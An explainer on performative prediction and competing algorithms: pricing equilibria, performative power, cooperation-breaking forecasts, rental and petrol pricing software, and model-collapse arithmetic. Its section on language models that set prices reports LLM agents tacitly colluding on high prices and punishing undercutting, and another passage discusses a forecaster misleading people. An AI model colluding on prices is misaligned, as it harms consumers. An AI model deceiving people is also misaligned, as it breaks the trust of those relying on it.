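With a charge of t per unit of price, a firm that retrains settles where P_i + t = 0, because it treats its demand as fixed. At the total optimum P_i is −17.5, so t must be 17.5 to keep the firms at a price of 35.

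A firm that anticipates its own influence settles where P_i + Q_i + t = 0. At a price of 35, Q_i is 35 and P_i + Q_i is 17.5, so t must be −17.5. The authority would have to pay the firm 17.5 for each unit of price, or the firm would undercut its rival.

In both cases, the correction equals the part of the slope that the firm leaves out, measured at the total optimum. A firm that retrains leaves out Q_i + R_i = 35 − 17.5 = 17.5, and a firm that anticipates its own influence leaves out R_i = −17.5. These amounts are the same size only because the cross effect is 0.5. At 0.8, the charge on firms that retrain would be 8.75, and the subsidy to firms that anticipate their influence would be 35. For goods that people buy together, with a cross effect of −0.5, the authority would have to charge both kinds of firm, 31.5 for those that retrain and 10.5 for those that anticipate their influence.

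The table gives each firm's price, with the total loss in brackets. The totals exclude the payments, which the authority can return or collect in fixed sums that don't depend on prices.

| Correction | Firms that retrain | Firms that anticipate their own influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 (−3528) | 30 (−3600) |
| Charge of 17.5 | 35 (−3675) | 25 (−3375) |
| Subsidy of 17.5 | 49 (−3087) | 35 (−3675) |

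If the authority misjudges how the firms learn, the total is worse than if it had done nothing. The right correction can also change over time. Narang and colleagues expect the Nash profile to become the more natural outcome as learning methods become more sophisticated, so the authority would eventually have to replace its charge with a subsidy. In between, the firms would need neither, because firms that count exactly half of their own influence settle at 35 without help.

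An authority that can observe the firms' losses could find out by trial whether a charge helps or hurts. A charge of 10 lowers their total loss from −3528 to −3648 if the firms retrain, but raises it from −3600 to about −3490 if they anticipate their own influence.

### Shared objectives, common prices and slower retraining

The firms could also agree to minimise the sum of their losses. If they retrain with the data held fixed, firm 1's price has no effect on firm 2's loss, so each firm still sets P_i to zero and charges 42. If the firms know how their prices affect both firms' demand, the shared objective adds R_i to the slope and they charge 35.

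A common price works in a similar way. If both firms must charge the same price and they retrain, they still end up at 42, but they get there faster because the difference between their prices was the part that shrank slowly. If they account for how demand reacts to the common price, they choose 35. This works because the firms are identical. When two agents differ, a common model can be a poor fit for both, as it was for the two forecasters who shared one forecast.

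Slower retraining can stop prices from overshooting, and where several stable profiles exist, it can affect which one the firms reach, but it doesn't change which profiles are stable.

| Change | Where firms that retrain settle | Where firms that anticipate demand settle | What it changes for firms that retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct charge or subsidy | 35 | 35 | The point reached |
| Shared objective | 42 | 35 | Nothing |
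| Common price | 42 | 35 | The path |
| Smaller steps | 42 | 30 | The path |

A binding rule that fixes both prices at 35 would work no matter how the firms learn, but someone has to know that 35 is the right price and enforce the rule. Without enforcement, a firm that anticipates its own influence would gain by cutting its price.

Firms that expect to meet again may keep their prices at 35 anyway. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, model two sellers with linear demand who charge a high price until one of them cuts it, and then charge the Nash price forever. In the price example, a firm that cuts its price from 35 to 30 lowers its loss from −1837.5 to −1875 for one round, but its loss is −1800 in every later round. It gains 37.5 once and loses 37.5 in each round after that. The firm therefore keeps its price at 35 if it gives each round at least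 half as much weight as the round before.

The price of 35 is then an equilibrium of the repeated game, although it is not a Nash profile in a single round. In Keppo and colleagues' model, such an arrangement is harder to sustain if one seller is less patient than the other or cannot see the other's prices reliably.

### Whose losses the total counts

The total optimum in the price example is the price that a cartel would set, because it minimises the firms' combined loss and ignores their customers. When the firms move from the Nash price of 30 to 35, their total loss improves by 75. Customers pay 5 more per unit on about 89 units at each firm, which costs them about 888 altogether. (This measures their loss by the area under the demand curve.)

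When the firms move from the stable price of 42 to 35, customers gain about 1200 and the firms gain 147. So the charge on firms that retrain helps everyone in the example, whereas the subsidy to firms that anticipate their own influence helps the firms at their customers' expense.

An authority that weighted customers' money and the firms' losses equally would want a price of zero, because supplying the good costs nothing in this example. With a realistic supply cost, the best price would be higher.

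Customers sometimes prefer the total optimum to the Nash profile. For goods that people buy together, with a cross effect of −0.5, the Nash price is 23.3 and the total optimum price is 21, so an agreement to charge less benefits both the firms and their customers.

The sign of R_i alone therefore doesn't determine whether rivals should take R_i into account. Competition authorities generally want sellers of competing products to ignore how a high price benefits their rivals. In other settings, the people affected might want the deployers to consider their effects on one another, as when universities' admission rules encourage wasteful exam preparation.

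### Power over a population

An authority needs a measure other than a deployer's losses to find out how much the deployer could affect people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed one in *Performative Power*. For each model the deployer could deploy, they take the distance between each person's current data and the data that person would produce under that model, and average it over the population. The deployer's performative power is the largest such average.

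For example, suppose the most influential change a video site could make to its recommendations would shift the time each viewer spends on a certain genre by two hours a week on average. The site's power over this behaviour is then two hours a week. An investigator doesn't need to know the site's objective, its prices or who its competitors are. The average effect of any single change the investigator can study is a lower bound on the site's power.

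The measure also links the stable and Nash profiles. In a Nash profile, the expected loss of firm i's model on current data is within L_z times the firm's power of the lowest possible loss on those data, where L_z bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. If every firm has little power, each model is therefore nearly the best one for current data, so the profile nearly meets the condition for stability. The firms could still have a large influence together, for instance if the same investors own all of them and have them coordinate.

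In the paper's classification example, power harms people who deploy no model. Suppose a lender approves applicants above a cutoff credit score, applicants can raise their scores at a cost of 1 per point, and a loan is worth 10 to each of them. Half of the applicants with an original score of 50 would repay. A lender that trains on the original scores sets the cutoff at 50, while one that anticipates the reaction sets it at 60, so that only people who started at 50 or above find it worth reaching. The higher cutoff makes the lender's decisions more accurate, but an applicant who started at 50 spends 10 to get a loan worth 10 and gains nothing.

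Competition can remove this power. In a version with two lenders, applicants go to whichever lender offers them more, and neither lender may choose a rule that loses it money. Both lenders then have zero power in a symmetric Nash equilibrium. This result relies on applicants switching for any advantage, however small.

*Performative Power* also estimates power in a real market, using a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Moving an advert from the second display slot to the first raised clicks by 0.0048 per impression, or 21% of the average rate in the second slot. This is a lower bound on the search engine's power over clicks, assuming that the adverts shown to one person don't affect what other people click on. The estimate does not show which profile the market is in or whether anyone is harmed. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner treat high power as a reason to investigate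 further, and say that showing harm requires a separate argument.

### Accurate forecasts that stop people from cooperating

Even a single, perfectly accurate forecaster can leave people badly off. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) studies people who see a forecast of who will contribute to a common cause, such as protecting a shared resource, and then decide whether to contribute themselves. If too few people contribute, everyone risks losing what they have. People who trust the forecast contribute only if they expect the group to be exactly one contributor short without them.

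Suppose a cause needs five contributors out of ten people. The forecaster retrains by predicting that everyone will repeat their last action. If the forecaster first predicts seven contributors, everyone expects enough others to contribute, so nobody does. The forecaster then predicts that nobody will contribute. One person alone cannot make up the shortfall, so nobody contributes and the forecast is correct from then on.

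If the first forecast lists exactly five contributors, each of them expects four others to contribute and does so too, while the other five see that the cause has enough support and don't contribute, so this forecast is also correct. If the first forecast lists four, six people contribute in the first round and none in the second.

The forecasts of zero and five contributors both have no error, so each is performatively stable and performatively optimal. But the ten people do much better under the forecast of five. In Góis and colleagues' simulations, everyone starts with 1, contributing costs 0.2, and if the group fails, each person loses everything with probability 0.4. The ten people therefore end up with an expected total of 9 if five contribute and 6 if nobody does.

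Góis and colleagues prove that retraining usually leads to the bad outcome in a single group where everyone fully trusts the forecast and one contributor is not enough. The number of contributors settles within two rounds, and the probability that it settles above zero is bounded by a term proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of people. In the example, if the first forecast is equally likely to be any number of contributors from zero to ten, the cause succeeds with probability 1/11. With 100 people and a threshold of 50, the probability is 1/101.

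They also simulated 20 people playing 20 rounds in a network where each person had two neighbours on average. A neural network made the forecasts, and people trusted them less after errors. When the researchers trained the neural network for accuracy, very few people cooperated unless the required share of contributors was only 20% or 30%. Training it to help groups succeed led more groups to do so but made the forecasts less accurate.

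Sometimes no forecast is both accurate and good for everyone. Suppose three people stand in a row, and each person's group consists of that person and any immediate neighbours. Every group needs two contributors. The people at the ends need the middle person to contribute, but if both ends contribute, the middle person doesn't have to. The only correct forecast is that nobody contributes. To get all three to contribute, the forecaster has to mislead the middle person, who gradually loses trust in the forecasts. In one of the cases that Góis and colleagues solve, the best strategy for welfare is to mislead for a few rounds, allow a failure in order to rebuild trust, and repeat.

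Training for welfare in these simulations required knowing how people make decisions, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. Góis and colleagues also reject deliberately wrong forecasts as unethical. But when several forecasts would be correct, as in the group of ten, a forecaster that optimizes only for accuracy still affects which outcome people get.

### Pricing software for flats and petrol

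The best evidence from a real market where many parties deploy models comes from US rental housing. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied more than 37,000 buildings with 7.2 million flats from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, landlords used pricing software for 25% of the buildings and 33% of the flats.

Landlords with the software charged less than others during the recession and more during the recovery, which is consistent with the software reacting faster to demand. But in neighbourhoods where more buildings had the software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Faster reactions alone would not explain this combination, but coordination or higher costs in those neighbourhoods could.

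To separate these explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated demand in ten cities and compared two models of how landlords set rents. In one, each landlord maximises its own profit, which corresponds to P_i + Q_i = 0. In the other, users of the software also count one another's profits, which adds R_i to the left side of that equation for those users. The data favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same software, but not across users of different software. The estimated effect is $53 a month for each of 4.2 million flats, or about $2.7 billion a year.

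The outcome resembles a total optimum within each group of users and a Nash profile between the groups. The match is closer than in most examples because the test uses nearly the same conditions as the definitions. Still, neither account describes landlords who retrain while ignoring their own influence, which can also lead to high prices and empty flats. Calder-Wang and Kim stress that their results are not forensic evidence of collusion.

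*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software, but prices did not change when a station with no local competitor adopted it. If the software had mainly changed how well stations accounted for their own influence, prices would probably have changed at the stations without competitors too. The result therefore suggests that competing stations moved from something like the Nash profile towards the total optimum, but margins alone don't show how close they came to it.

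US authorities have responded by restricting the software. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose products have more than 80% of the market for rent-setting software. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, RealPage has to stop using competitors' non-public data to set rents and remove features that limit price cuts. The law firm Reed Smith adds that a court-approved monitor will oversee the company. Shelterforce (2025), a housing publication, reports in a later update that New York and California became the first states to ban the use of such software to set rents.

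The data rule makes it harder for landlords to work out R_i, since a firm that sees only its own sales cannot calculate its effect on a rival. Firms may still be able to coordinate by watching one another's public prices.

### Language models that set prices

Language-model agents can keep prices high even when they see only public prices and their own sales results. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own demand and profit. The instructions told the agents to maximise long-term profit and did not suggest coordination. The agents quickly settled on prices well above the Nash price, and with one version of the instructions they earned nearly monopoly profits. In a later version of the paper, the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

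A price above the Nash price does not by itself show coordination. In the price example, the total optimum is 17% above the Nash price and the stable price is 40% above it, so firms that merely ignore their own influence can charge more than a cartel. Fish and colleagues looked for further evidence in the agents' behaviour and found that the agents responded to a rival's low price with several rounds of low prices. When they reset a run and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices.

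Keppo and colleagues studied the same question by varying how far ahead the agents looked. Their agents, based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, were not given the demand function. In preliminary tests, the agents still came within 5% of both the monopoly price and the one-round Nash price, so they did account for their own influence.

| Sellers | Average price compared with the Nash price |
|---|---|
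| Two short-sighted agents | about the same |
| Two patient agents | 22% higher |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% higher |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% higher |
| Three patient agents | 36% higher |
| Four patient agents | 11% higher |
| Five patient agents | 3% higher |

The short-sighted pairs reached the Nash profile. The patient pairs moved from there towards the total optimum by reacting to past prices. The definitions of the three profiles don't include such reactions, so the comparison is only an analogy for the patient pairs.

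How a firm uses a language model to set prices can matter as much as the instructions it gives the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied identical products where the cheapest seller gets all the demand, which puts the Nash price close to cost. They first tested 28 pairings of standard learning algorithms over ten million rounds, and 25 ended close to the Nash price. Language-model agents that chose one price per round after reading raw records of recent rounds, including the rival's prices, kept prices high when they faced each other. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and revised a range of prices every 25 rounds moved towards the Nash price.

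When agents with different set-ups competed, prices sometimes kept changing. One agent held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and the first occasionally cut its price to win back sales. This pattern fits none of the three profiles, because no fixed pair of prices describes it. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors have to examine how firms deploy an agent as well as its model and prompt.

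When many sellers use the same language model, their prices may align without any agreement. Cao and Hu (2026) argue in *LLM Collusion* that these sellers share the model's hidden preferences, and that infrequent retraining can then help keep prices high. Slower retraining may therefore affect where prices settle as well as the path they take when sellers share a model.

Instructions not to collude offer limited protection. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which a rule stated only in the prompt was unreliable, while an enforced rule worked. It also cites evidence that a single participant using a no-regret strategy can break up collusion between algorithms.

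People can also bring high prices down by overriding their pricing algorithms. In the laboratory experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could choose whether to hand their pricing to an algorithm. Prices were higher at first but fell in later games, as participants overrode the algorithm and undercut its prices. By contrast, *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) finds that prices rose when participants got ready-made algorithms or nudges to avoid price wars, but not when they got only advice from a language model.

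Buyers can also be harmed through their own software. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which harms consumers without any agreement between the platforms and sellers.

### Generative models that learn from one another's output

Developers of generative models affect one another through the text their models add to the web. The calculation below applies the three profiles to this case, using invented numbers.

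Suppose two developers train on new web text in each round. A fifth of it comes from people and each model writes two fifths. Some feature of the text, such as sentence length, has a variance of 100 in human writing, and its average is the same in all text. Developer i's model learns a variance θ_i. When the model writes, it favours typical sentences, so its output has only 64% of the variance it has learned. The variance of the next round's training text is therefore

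V = 20 + 0.256·θ_1 + 0.256·θ_2.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density the model assigns to the text. With the data held fixed, the best model has θ_i = V. If both models start at 100, retraining takes them to 71.2, 56.5 and 48.9, and eventually to 41.

| Profile | Variance each model learns | Variance of the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Nash | 26.9 | 33.8 |
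| Total optimum | 20.0 | 30.2 |

The text is least varied at the total optimum. Uniform text is easier to predict, so developers that anticipate their influence can lower their losses by making the web more uniform, much as forecasters can gain by making an event more predictable. Readers who value variety would prefer the stable profile, even though the developers' total loss is higher there.

The calculation is only an analogy for real training. Developers filter web text and keep old archives, so their data depend on more than the latest models. A single feature also cannot represent everything readers care about.

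Still, it shows how one developer's choices can affect the other. If developer 1 stopped favouring typical sentences when its model writes, and both kept retraining, the variance of the training text would rise from 41 to 58 for both developers. If developer 1 instead used human writing for three fifths of its own training text and split the rest equally between the two models' output, its model would learn a variance of about 77. The variance developer 2's model learns would rise to about 53, even though developer 2 trained it the same way as before, because developer 1's model would write more varied text.
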